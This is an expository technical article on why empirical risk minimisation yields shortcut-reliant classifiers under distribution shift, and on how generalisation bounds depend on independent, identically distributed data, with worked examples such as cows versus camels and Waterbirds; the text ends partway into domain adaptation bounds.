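# Why empirical risk minimisation gives brittle representations when the data change, and what generalisation theory loses without the i.i.d. assumption

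## What empirical risk minimisation is and what it means for the data to change

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the usual way to train a machine-learning model. It selects, from all the models under consideration, the one with the lowest average error on a sample of examples with known answers. A mathematical theory, most of which dates from the 1970s and 1980s, explains when the selected model will also do well on examples outside the sample. The theory assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, but often they do not. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, describe a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. The new scanner's images differ slightly from those of other scanners, and software trained on the other scanners' images performs badly on them.

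### Loss, risk and the sample average

A supervised learning problem has an input $x$, say a patient's cholesterol level, and a label $y$, say "healthy" or "heart disease". A classifier, or hypothesis, is a function $h$ that assigns a label to every input. For example, $h$ might predict "heart disease" when cholesterol is above a threshold and "healthy" when it is below. The hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of functions that can be chosen in training. In the cholesterol problem, this could be the set of all threshold classifiers. For a neural network, it is the set of all functions that the network can produce with some setting of its weights.

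A loss function $\ell(h(x), y)$ measures how badly the prediction $h(x)$ matches the label $y$. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights step by step in the direction that lowers the loss, so it can't use the zero-one loss, which is flat almost everywhere. Two-class networks therefore usually train on a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$, where $y = \pm 1$ and the sign of the real-valued score $f(x)$ gives the prediction. The logistic loss falls as the score moves further to the correct side, but it never reaches zero.

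The risk of a classifier is its expected loss over the distribution $P$ that generates the examples:

$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(x), y)].$$

Nobody knows $P$. What the engineer has is a training sample of $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and the average loss on that sample is the empirical risk. ERM minimises the empirical risk in place of the risk:

$$\hat{R}_n(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i), \qquad \hat{h} = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \hat{R}_n(h).$$

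In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991), Vapnik called this an induction principle. It assumes that the function with the lowest average loss on the sample also has a risk close to the lowest achievable in $\mathcal{H}$. Least squares and maximum likelihood are instances of ERM, so it covers much more than neural networks.

Empirical risk minimisation relies on the i.i.d. assumption, that examples are independent and identically distributed. In Vapnik's model of learning, inputs are drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, and labels follow a conditional distribution that is also fixed and unknown. "Independent" means that someone who knew $P$ would learn nothing about one example by seeing the others. Ten video frames of the same cow violate this, because they add ten to $n$ but provide little more information than one frame. "Identically distributed"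 means that every example, including those the model is used on after training, comes from the same $P$. Photographs from a second country may violate this. If both conditions hold, the empirical risk of any one fixed classifier $h$ is an average of $n$ independent losses, each with expected value $R_P(h)$, so by the law of large numbers it converges to $R_P(h)$ as $n$ grows.

Practitioners often make the i.i.d. assumption true themselves by pooling their data, shuffling it, and setting part of it aside for testing. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Accuracy on such a test set is in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on fresh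 examples from the training distribution. The paper observes that shuffling also erases the record of how the data vary from one writer to another, and that record would show which regularities hold for every writer.

### Ways for a distribution to change

The training distribution $P_{\text{train}}$ supplies the training examples, and the test distribution $P_{\text{test}}$ supplies the examples encountered in use. Distribution shift is any difference between them. Under shift, ERM still minimises the average loss over a sample from $P_{\text{train}}$, but the user cares about the test risk $R_{P_{\text{test}}}(h)$.

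If the two distributions may differ in any way whatever, learning is impossible. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, describes the extreme case: the pictures of cats and dogs stay exactly as they were, and every label flips. No amount of staring at unlabelled test pictures would reveal it. Researchers therefore sort shifts by what stays fixed, and they start from the two ways of factoring the joint distribution of inputs and labels:

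$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

Covariate shift changes $p(x)$, the frequency of each kind of input, and leaves $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged. Kouw and Loog illustrate it with a survey on whether a city is overpopulated. A pollster who stands in the main square meets mostly people from the crowded centre, who tend to say yes. The sample over-represents the centre, but the relationship between a person's address and opinion is the same as in a door-to-door survey.

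Label shift changes $p(y)$ but not $p(x \mid y)$. In a flu epidemic, many more patients have flu, but flu still produces the same symptoms. The shift also changes $p(y \mid x)$, since a fever is stronger evidence of flu during an epidemic.

In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes because the right answer for a given input changes. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States.

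Changes in the proportions of groups call for a different decomposition. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, write the training distribution as a mixture, in which group $g$ has its own distribution $p_g$ and makes up a share $\alpha_g$ of the data:

$$p(x, y) = \sum_g \alpha_g\, p_g(x, y).$$

The shares $\alpha_g$ can change while every $p_g$ stays the same. Many researchers, including Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, call this subpopulation shift. Suppose a company trains a speech recogniser on nine adults for every child and then sells it to primary schools. Adults and children each sound as they did before, but most of the speakers are now children.

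### Cows and camels

A thought experiment from Arjovsky and colleagues illustrates most of the argument about ERM under shift. It draws on cow images that Beery and colleagues discussed in 2018. Someone trains a network to tell cows from camels, using images in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network minimises its training error with the rule "green means cow, beige means camel", so it fails on cows on a sandy beach.

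To put numbers on it, let cows and camels be equally common, and let the animal's shape always give the right answer. The background agrees with the label (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of training images and in 5% of test images. Two animals and two backgrounds make four groups:

| Group | Training images per 1,000 | Test images per 1,000 | Background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
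| Cow on grass | 475 | 25 | right |
| Cow on sand | 25 | 475 | wrong |
| Camel on sand | 475 | 25 | right |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 475 | wrong |

A classifier that uses only the background misclassifies 5% of the training images and 95% of the test images, while one that uses only the shape makes no errors on either set. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, use a more extreme version of this example, in which every cow at test time stands in a desert and every camel in a meadow.

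Shape is a stable feature because its relation to the label is the same in training and in use. The background is a shortcut feature, also called a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label then changes. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, express the difference through $p(\text{feature} \mid y)$, which stays fixed for a stable feature and changes for a shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues instead ask that the expected label, given the feature, stay fixed. The two definitions can disagree when the label frequencies change. In the epidemic, for example, the chance of fever given flu is stable, but the chance of flu given fever is not. The definitions agree for the cows, because grass goes with "cow" 95% of the time in training and 5% of the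 time in the test, whichever of the two one conditions on. If the test images had kept the 95% agreement, the background would have been a stable feature and a good clue to the label.

In the scheme above, the cow and camel shift is a change in group proportions. It is also a covariate shift. The shape determines the label, so for a whole image $x$ the probability $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in both sets, and only the frequencies of the images differ. (Dive into Deep Learning makes the general point that a deterministic label satisfies the covariate shift condition.) But a classifier that uses only the background depends on $p(y \mid \text{background})$, which has reversed. Whether the shift is harmful therefore depends on which properties of the image the classifier uses.

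### Representation and last layer

A neural network computes its answer in layers. The representation $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features that the network computes from the input $x$ just before its last layer. The last layer is a linear classifier with weights $w$ that turns this vector into a score, $f(x) = w^\top \phi(x)$, where we leave out the constant term.

For the animals, the simplest useful representation has two entries. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a cow's shape and $-1$ for a camel's, let $b$ be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand, and code "cow" as $+1$. The score is then

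$$f(x) = w_s\, s + w_b\, b.$$

The weights $(w_s, w_b) = (0, 1)$ give the background-only classifier and $(1, 0)$ the shape-only one. With intermediate weights such as $(1, 0.5)$, the shape term always outweighs the background term, so the classifier makes no errors on either set even though it uses the shortcut. Real features are less clean. If bushes half hide a cow, the network might compute $s = 0.3$, and if the cow also stands on sand, the score is $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$ and the classifier outputs "camel". Moderate reliance on a shortcut can therefore cause errors on hard images even when it causes none on easy ones.

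ERM fits $w$ and $\phi$ together. When the result is brittle, the representation may have failed to capture the shape, or the last layer may have given the shape too little weight. The boundary between these faults is blurred because a predictor can be split into a representation and a classifier in more than one way. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the classifier can undo any invertible transformation of the representation. For example, doubling $s$ and halving $w_s$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the size of a last-layer weight means little without the scale of its feature.

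### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The standard dataset with this structure is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show ocean or lakes, the land scenes bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of each class appears against the matching background. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding such groups automatically, lists the counts:

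| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 5,794 |

(Kirichenko and colleagues print the same four training counts against the wrong groups. Sagawa and colleagues confirm that the 56 are waterbirds on land.)

In the Waterbirds test set, the backgrounds are balanced within each class, not reversed as they are for the cows and camels. A classifier that uses only the background misclassifies 240 of the 4,795 training images, about 5%, and exactly half of the test images. Unlike the cows and camels, Waterbirds also has classes of unequal size, so the background predicts one class more reliably than the other in training. There, 98% of the birds on land backgrounds are landbirds, but only 85% of the birds on water backgrounds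 are waterbirds. In the test set, the background gives no information about the class, because about 78% of the birds are landbirds on either background.

Sagawa and colleagues balanced the test set to measure accuracy on the rare groups precisely. A test set as skewed as the training set would have held about 64 waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 75% measured on 64 images has a standard error of more than five percentage points. The balanced test set has 642 such images, which brings the standard error below two points. They balanced the validation set, used for tuning, in the same way, and they concede that tuning would be harder and noisier in practice, where the validation data would probably be skewed too.

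Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}}(h) = \min_g \text{Acc}_g(h).$$

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups in the table. The background-only classifier gets every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The measure suits shifts in group proportions because accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy for any shares $\alpha_g$, including when a single group makes up the whole test set. If the groups are labelled, it also reveals the problem before any shift, because on fresh images from the training distribution the background-only classifier scores 95% on average but 0% on its worst group.

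"Average accuracy" on Waterbirds is often a weighted average. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set to estimate in-distribution accuracy. With this weighting, the background-only classifier scores 95%, compared with 50% for a plain average over the test images. Their ERM-trained network of 2019 scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. In October 2026, Jo and colleagues still used the dataset as a benchmark for new training methods.

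Both examples raise the question of what the theory's guarantees still imply about a classifier once the proportions of the groups have changed. They also raise the question of why training would make a classifier rely on a feature like the background at all. On the cows and camels, the shape-only classifier has zero error on the training images and the background-only classifier has an error of 5%, so the shape-only classifier is better by ERM's own criterion. Nagarajan and colleagues stress how odd it is that networks still come to rely on the background in tasks where the shape alone would be enough.

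## Where generalisation proofs rely on independent and identically distributed data

The law of large numbers guarantees that the empirical risk of one classifier, fixed in advance, approaches its true risk. But ERM uses the sample to choose its classifier, so the guarantee can fail even with i.i.d. data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, describe a classifier that stores the label of every training input and predicts $+1$ for any other input. Its empirical risk is zero, so ERM may select it. If both labels are equally common, it gets half of all new inputs wrong. A guarantee for ERM therefore has to cover every classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ at the same time, because any of them might have the lowest training error.

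### The bound for a finite class

The simplest such guarantee, which takes four lines to prove, assumes that $\mathcal{H}$ contains a finite number $|\mathcal{H}|$ of classifiers and that the loss lies between 0 and 1.

Line 1 concerns a single classifier $h$, chosen without looking at the sample. Write $Z_i = \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$ for its loss on example $i$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[Z_i] = R_P(h) \ \text{ for every } i, \quad\text{so}\quad \mathbb{E}[\hat{R}_n(h)] = R_P(h).$$

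This line uses "identically distributed". Each training example must come from the same $P$ that defines the risk.

Line 2 is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average strays from its expected value. For any $s > 0$,

$$\Pr\big[\hat{R}_n(h) - R_P(h) \ge \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-sn\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^n e^{s(Z_i - R_P(h))}\Big] = e^{-sn\varepsilon} \prod_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(Z_i - R_P(h))}\big] \le e^{-sn\varepsilon + ns^2/8}.$$

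The middle equality uses independence, since the expectation of a product need not equal the product of the expectations when the factors are dependent. The first step is Markov's inequality, and the last holds for any variable confined to an interval of length 1. Setting $s = 4\varepsilon$ gives the bound $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Deviations in the other direction have the same bound, so the probability of a gap of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

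Line 3 is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Hence

$$\Pr\big[\text{some } h \in \mathcal{H} \text{ has } |\hat{R}_n(h) - R_P(h)| \ge \varepsilon\big] \le 2|\mathcal{H}|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

This line assumes nothing about the data.

Line 4 sets the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solves for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

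$$|\hat{R}_n(h) - R_P(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With a million classifiers (roughly what 20 yes-or-no design choices produce), 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, $\ln|\mathcal{H}| \approx 13.8$ and $\ln(2/\delta) \approx 3.7$, so the gap is at most $\sqrt{17.5/20{,}000} \approx 0.030$, or 3 percentage points. For a single classifier it would be at most 1.4 points, so choosing among a million only about doubles the bound. The true risk of the classifier that ERM selects is also within 6 points of that of the best classifier in $\mathcal{H}$. The selected classifier's true risk is at most 3 points above its empirical risk, which is no higher than the best classifier's empirical risk. The best classifier's empirical risk is in turn at most 3 points above its true risk.

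### Infinite classes

A cholesterol scale has infinitely many possible thresholds, so $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ is infinite and the bound is useless as it stands. But the cholesterol levels of 10,000 patients divide the scale into at most 10,001 intervals, and all thresholds in the same interval make the same predictions on those patients. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore counted labellings instead of classifiers. Let $N(\mathcal{H}, n)$ be the largest number of different labellings that $\mathcal{H}$ can produce on $n$ inputs.

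The true risk still depends on inputs outside the sample. Symmetrisation removes it from the argument by imagining a second sample of $n$ examples from $P$, the ghost sample. If a classifier's empirical risk is far from its true risk, it is probably also far from its average loss on the ghost sample. It is then enough to compare two finite samples, on which $\mathcal{H}$ produces at most $N(\mathcal{H}, 2n)$ labellings. The union bound over labellings gives, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf derive it,

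$$\Pr\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} |\hat{R}_n(h) - R_P(h)| > \varepsilon\Big] \le 2N(\mathcal{H}, 2n)\, e^{-n\varepsilon^2/4}.$$

For thresholds and 10,000 examples, the gap at 95% confidence is about 7 points.

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension $d$ of $\mathcal{H}$ is the size of the largest set of inputs that $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way. For the cholesterol thresholds $d = 1$, because no threshold labels the lower of two levels "heart disease" and the higher "healthy". When $d$ is finite and $n \ge d$, $\mathcal{H}$ can label $n$ inputs in at most $(en/d)^d$ ways. This number grows only polynomially in $n$, so the exponential factor outweighs it and the bound tends to zero as $n$ grows.

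Rademacher complexity measures how well $\mathcal{H}$ can fit noise on the data at hand. Give each input a label $\sigma_i = \pm 1$ by tossing a fair coin, find the function in $\mathcal{H}$ that agrees best with the coins, and average over samples and tosses:

$$\mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big(\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)\big)\Big].$$

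With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every $h$ satisfies $R_P(h) \le \hat{R}_n(h) + 2\mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{H}) + \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$. Unlike the VC dimension, the Rademacher complexity $\mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{H})$ depends on the distribution, and it usually gives tighter bounds.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the classical proof. It begins with McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function that changes little when one example changes. Here the function is the largest gap over $\mathcal{H}$, and this step needs independence, as Hoeffding's inequality does. The next step, symmetrisation, needs the examples to be both independent and identically distributed. The coin $\sigma_i$ decides whether to swap training example $i$ with ghost example $i$, and the argument requires that a swap leave all probabilities unchanged. A swap changes them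 if the training images come from pastures and the ghost images from beaches. It also changes them if example $i$ is a near-copy of example $i+1$, because the swap separates the two copies.

### When the test distribution is different

Suppose the examples are still independent, but the classifier is trained on images from $P_{\text{train}}$ and then used on images from $P_{\text{test}}$. The proof remains correct because it does not involve the test images. But the theorem bounds $R_{P_{\text{train}}}(h)$, while the user needs a bound on $R_{P_{\text{test}}}(h)$.

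On 10,000 images of cows and camels from $P_{\text{train}}$, the background-only classifier makes about 500 mistakes. If it belongs to a class of a million classifiers, the theorem bounds its risk under $P_{\text{train}}$ between about 2% and 8%. That risk is in fact 5%, but the classifier gets 95% of the test images wrong. Using a million training images would narrow the margin around 5% from 3 percentage points to 0.3, but the test error would still be 95%.

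The general form of these guarantees, as given by Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, makes the dependence easy to see:

$$\Pr_{S \sim \mathcal{D}^m}\big\{|R_S(h) - R_{\mathcal{D}}(h)| \le \varepsilon\big\} \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The sample $S$ is drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the risk is defined over the same $\mathcal{D}$. Redko and colleagues give the example of an office worker who copies a spam filter's settings from a corporate mailbox to a home computer, where the filter then flags personal messages as spam. Any guarantee for the corporate mail remains valid, but it does not apply to the mail at home.

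Training examples drawn from different distributions are much less of a problem. Hoeffding's inequality holds for independent variables with different distributions, and the sample average is then likely to be close to the average of their expected values. If half of the photographs come from each of two countries, the theorem bounds the average of the two countries' risks, which is the right quantity for a user who will see photographs from the two countries in equal proportions.

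It isn't always obvious which part of the i.i.d. assumption a dataset violates. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf cite drug discovery as a heavy violation of independence, because chemists hand-pick the few compounds they can afford to test. Arguably, the more serious problem is that the data aren't identically distributed, since the hand-picked compounds don't represent the ones the classifier will later screen.

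A held-out set, which engineers keep out of training to check the result, does not solve the problem if it also comes from $P_{\text{train}}$. One finished classifier can be checked without a union bound because it did not depend on the held-out images, and 1,000 images are enough to estimate its risk under $P_{\text{train}}$ to within about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. But the background-only classifier would make about 50 mistakes on those images, so the engineer would again conclude that its error is about 5%.

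Better analysis of the held-out images cannot fix this. Suppose one customer will use the classifier on images where the background agrees with the label 95% of the time, and another will use it on images where the background agrees 5% of the time. The held-out set comes from $P_{\text{train}}$ in both cases, so any statistic computed from it has the same distribution for both customers, but the background-only classifier's error will be 5% for the first and 95% for the second. Worst-group accuracy would reveal the shortcut if the engineer labelled the backgrounds, but whether the shortcut will do harm depends on the customer. If the background had matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy would not reveal the shortcut either, because the shape-only and background-only classifiers would both score 100%, even though their accuracy could differ greatly under shift.

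### When the examples depend on one another

Now suppose every image comes from the right distribution, but the 10,000 images are frames from 100 video clips of different animals, with 100 nearly identical frames per clip. Line 1 of the proof still holds, since each frame is a draw from $P$, but the product in line 2 no longer factorises because frames from the same clip are dependent. If the frames within a clip are exact copies, the average over 10,000 frames equals an average over 100 independent clips, and the correct bound has $n = 100$. For a million classifiers at 95% confidence, the bound on the gap grows from 3 points to $\sqrt{17.5/200} \approx 0.30$, or 30 points.

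The effective sample size is the number of independent examples that would give the same precision. Weaker dependence reduces it less. If a classifier's losses on two frames of the same clip have correlation $\rho$ and each clip has $m$ frames, the variance of the average loss is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as large as for independent frames. With $m = 100$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the 10,000 frames give the same precision as about 900 independent ones. Collecting more clips makes up for the lost precision, but no amount of data from $P_{\text{train}}$ corrects for a distribution shift.

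Dependence can also make the error on held-out data misleadingly low. If the engineer holds out a random tenth of the frames, each held-out frame has about 90 near-copies in the training set, so a classifier that only memorises images will score well on the held-out frames. Holding out whole clips avoids this. Ten held-out clips determine the risk only to within about 43 percentage points, but this wide margin more accurately reflects how little information the data contain.

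Often the data have no clean boundaries like those between clips. For a continuous stream, theorists usually assume that it is stationary, meaning that the joint distribution of any run of consecutive examples is the same at all times, and that it is mixing, meaning that the influence of the past fades. Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, use the coefficient

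$$\beta(k) = \sup_t\, \mathbb{E}_{B}\Big[\sup_{A}\big|\Pr[A \mid B] - \Pr[A]\big|\Big],$$

where $B$ ranges over the history up to time $t$ and $A$ over events at least $k$ steps later. It measures how much knowledge of the past can alter the probabilities of what happens after a gap of $k$ steps. A sequence is $\beta$-mixing if $\beta(k)$ goes to zero as $k$ grows.

Blocking turns this into a generalisation bound. Cut a sequence of $m = 2a\mu$ examples into $2\mu$ consecutive blocks of length $a$ and look at every other block. The blocks that remain are separated by gaps of length $a$, so they are almost independent. In 1994 Yu, in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences*, coupled them with blocks that are exactly independent, so that the classical theory applies. In Mohri and Rostamizadeh's version, the replacement adds $2(\mu - 1)\beta(a)$ to the failure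 probability. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}_m(h) + 2\mathcal{R}_\mu(\mathcal{H}) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2\mu}}, \qquad \delta' = \delta - 2(\mu - 1)\beta(a).$$

The number of blocks, $\mu$, has taken the place of the number of examples.

Suppose a roadside camera records 10,000 frames, the light switches between sun and shade with probability 5% at each frame, and nothing else carries over from one frame to the next. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives explicit effective sample sizes for two-state Markov chains like this one. It uses the fact that $\beta(k)$ shrinks like $|\lambda_2|^k$, where $\lambda_2$ is the eigenvalue of the transition matrix other than 1, here 0.9. Blocks of 100 frames give $\mu = 50$ and add only about 0.13 percentage points to the failure probability, but the last term of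 the bound is 19 percentage points, compared with about 1 for independent frames. Blocks of 50 frames would double $\mu$ but add far more to the failure probability than the 5% allowed.

Blocking counts these data as 50 independent frames, which is much too pessimistic. If a fixed classifier's loss depends only on the light, its losses on frames $k$ steps apart have correlation $0.9^k$, and their average has the same variance as an average over about 530 independent frames. Some of the reduction in effective sample size comes from the proof technique, and *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) avoids much of it for the square loss. In that paper's bound, mixing enters directly only through an added higher-order term, so it does not divide the sample size.

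Work from the past two years mostly extends blocking to new kinds of data. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) keeps one example per block. When dependence fades exponentially, the spacing between these examples has to grow only with $\log m$, so the effective sample size is about $m/\log m$, although the added failure probability shrinks only like $1/\log m$. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026) applies a similar count to deep Q-learning, in which a network learns from the successive steps of an agent's behaviour. A dataset's effective sample size also depends on what the data are used for. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) uses separate ones for estimating an average loss and for matching the training inputs to the test inputs.

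Data from a social network have no time order along which dependence could fade. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition*, instead limit how much each person's data can affect any other person's when everyone else's are held fixed. They add up the influences on each person and require the largest sum, $\alpha$, to be below 1; just above 1, extreme dependence becomes possible. The exponent in the resulting concentration inequality is proportional to $(1 - \alpha)n$. If each pupil in a school has ten friends who each exert an influence of 0.05, then $\alpha = 0.5$, and the exponent halves, as it would if half the pupils were removed from the sample.

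Dagan and colleagues still assume that every training example and the test example have the same distribution, and stationarity imposes the same condition on a stream. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2016), in *Generalization bounds for non-stationary mixing processes*, drop this condition and let the distribution change over time. Their bound has an extra term for the discrepancy between the training and target distributions, and this term does not shrink as the sample grows.

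### Guarantees that need less than independence

A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Suppose someone picks a farm at random and photographs 10,000 animals there, each chosen independently. The images are exchangeable but not independent, because a green field in one makes green fields in the others more likely. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence can be generated this way, by choosing a distribution at random and then drawing independently from it. The finite-class bound then holds for the chosen farm, but the 10,000 images are still only one draw from the population of farms.

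Exchangeability also explains why shuffled benchmarks agree so well with the theory. Hoeffding's inequality holds for sampling without replacement, so a fixed classifier's error on a random half of any fixed pool of images predicts its error on the other half, wherever the images came from. The guarantee covers only that pool, because the randomness comes from the shuffle.

Martingale bounds suit data that arrive in order. We can compute the expectation of the product in line 2 one factor at a time, from last to first, conditioning each factor on everything that came before it. This requires only that each deviation have mean zero given the past. The argument gives Azuma's inequality, which is almost as strong as Hoeffding's but controls a different quantity.

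The words in a document depend on each other, so an i.i.d. bound for a language model has to count whole documents as data points. Modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, as Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) instead counted tokens, the words and word fragments that a model predicts one by one. Their martingale bound compares the model's training loss with the loss it would have if each token were redrawn while the text before it stayed the same. The bound therefore covers only contexts from the training set. Good prediction in those contexts suggests good performance on new sequences, but the bound does not prove it, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge.

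Online learning assumes nothing about where the data come from. In each round the learner receives an input, predicts its label, and then sees the correct one. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$, chosen in hindsight. A standard algorithm starts with equal weights on all classifiers, lowers the weight of each one that makes a mistake, and predicts using a classifier drawn at random in proportion to the weights. With a suitable rate of adjustment, its expected regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{T \ln|\mathcal{H}|/2}$ on every sequence, including one that an adversary has fixed in advance. For a million classifiers and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 263 more mistakes than the best classifier makes, or 2.6 percentage points of extra error, close to the 3 points of the i.i.d. bound.

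Suppose the first 5,000 of those rounds show cows and camels from $P_{\text{train}}$ and the last 5,000 show them from $P_{\text{test}}$. The background-only classifier makes about 5,000 mistakes in all. If the shape-only classifier is in $\mathcal{H}$, it makes none, so the online learner makes at most about 263 on average. It recovers from the shift because someone keeps supplying correct labels after the shift has happened. A classifier that someone trains once and then deploys has no such help. (The traffic of ideas goes both ways: *Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* (2011) takes a technique from online learning and derives bounds for dependent data that look much like the i.i.d. ones.)

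### Large networks strain the bounds even on i.i.d. data

Classical bounds can also be too loose to be informative, even without shift. A network with a million 32-bit weights has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. With 10,000 examples, the finite-class formula gives an upper bound of 33 on the generalisation gap. Such a bound is called vacuous because error rates cannot exceed 1.

Better measures of complexity don't necessarily give useful bounds. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave the images in a standard dataset random labels and found that ordinary networks could still learn every label. The Rademacher complexity of those networks on that sample is therefore close to its maximum, and the bound it gives is vacuous. Yet the same networks do well on fresh images when trained on the true labels.

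In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) construct problems in which gradient descent finds a classifier with almost no test error, but any bound that covers all of $\mathcal{H}$ at once is nearly vacuous, even if $\mathcal{H}$ contains only the classifiers that gradient descent returns. For a typical training sample, they exhibit another sample that looks just as typical, on which the trained classifier is almost entirely wrong. A uniform bound has to cover the trained classifier paired with this second sample, although a fresh sample would almost never produce such errors.

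Since then, the most concrete progress has come from compression. If a trained network can be described in few bits, the length of that description can replace $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ and may be far smaller. Lotfi and colleagues combined compression with token-level martingale bounds to obtain non-vacuous guarantees for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model from 2023. Finzi and colleagues tightened the method and tested it on the Pythia models, also from 2023. In a typical case, their bound on the gap is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit of log loss). For comparison, the training loss is about 2 and the loss from random guessing is about 11. The calculation requires the training text, so outsiders cannot repeat it for the leading models of 2026. The bound also covers only a compressed and smoothed copy of the network, so Nagarajan and Kolter's objection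 still applies to the original.

Even a complete solution to this problem would guarantee performance only on data from $P_{\text{train}}$. The background-only classifier has one nonzero weight and comes from a class small enough for the classical bounds to work well, but it still fails on 95% of the test images.

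## Error bounds for a changed test distribution, and what they cannot guarantee

An i.i.d. bound covers only the training distribution, so a guarantee for the test distribution needs some information about how the two differ. Unlabelled inputs from the test distribution are usually easier to get than labels. For example, a hospital with a new scanner can collect thousands of images before a radiologist labels any. Domain adaptation is the study of what a learner can do with labelled examples from $P_{\text{train}}$ and unlabelled inputs from $P_{\text{test}}$. The field's standard bound comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010).

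### Training error, divergence and λ

The bound is for two-class problems with the zero-one loss. Write $D_{\text{train}}(h, h')$ for the probability that classifiers $h$ and $h'$ give different answers on an input from $P_{\text{train}}$, and $D_{\text{test}}(h, h')$ for the same probability under $P_{\text{test}}$. Neither involves the true labels. The $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence is twice the largest change in this disagreement rate over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$:

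$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} = 2 \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big|D_{\text{train}}(h, h') - D_{\text{test}}(h, h')\big|.$$

The best joint hypothesis $h^*$ is the classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest sum of training and test risk, and $\lambda$ is that sum:

$$\lambda = R_{P_{\text{train}}}(h^*) + R_{P_{\text{test}}}(h^*).$$

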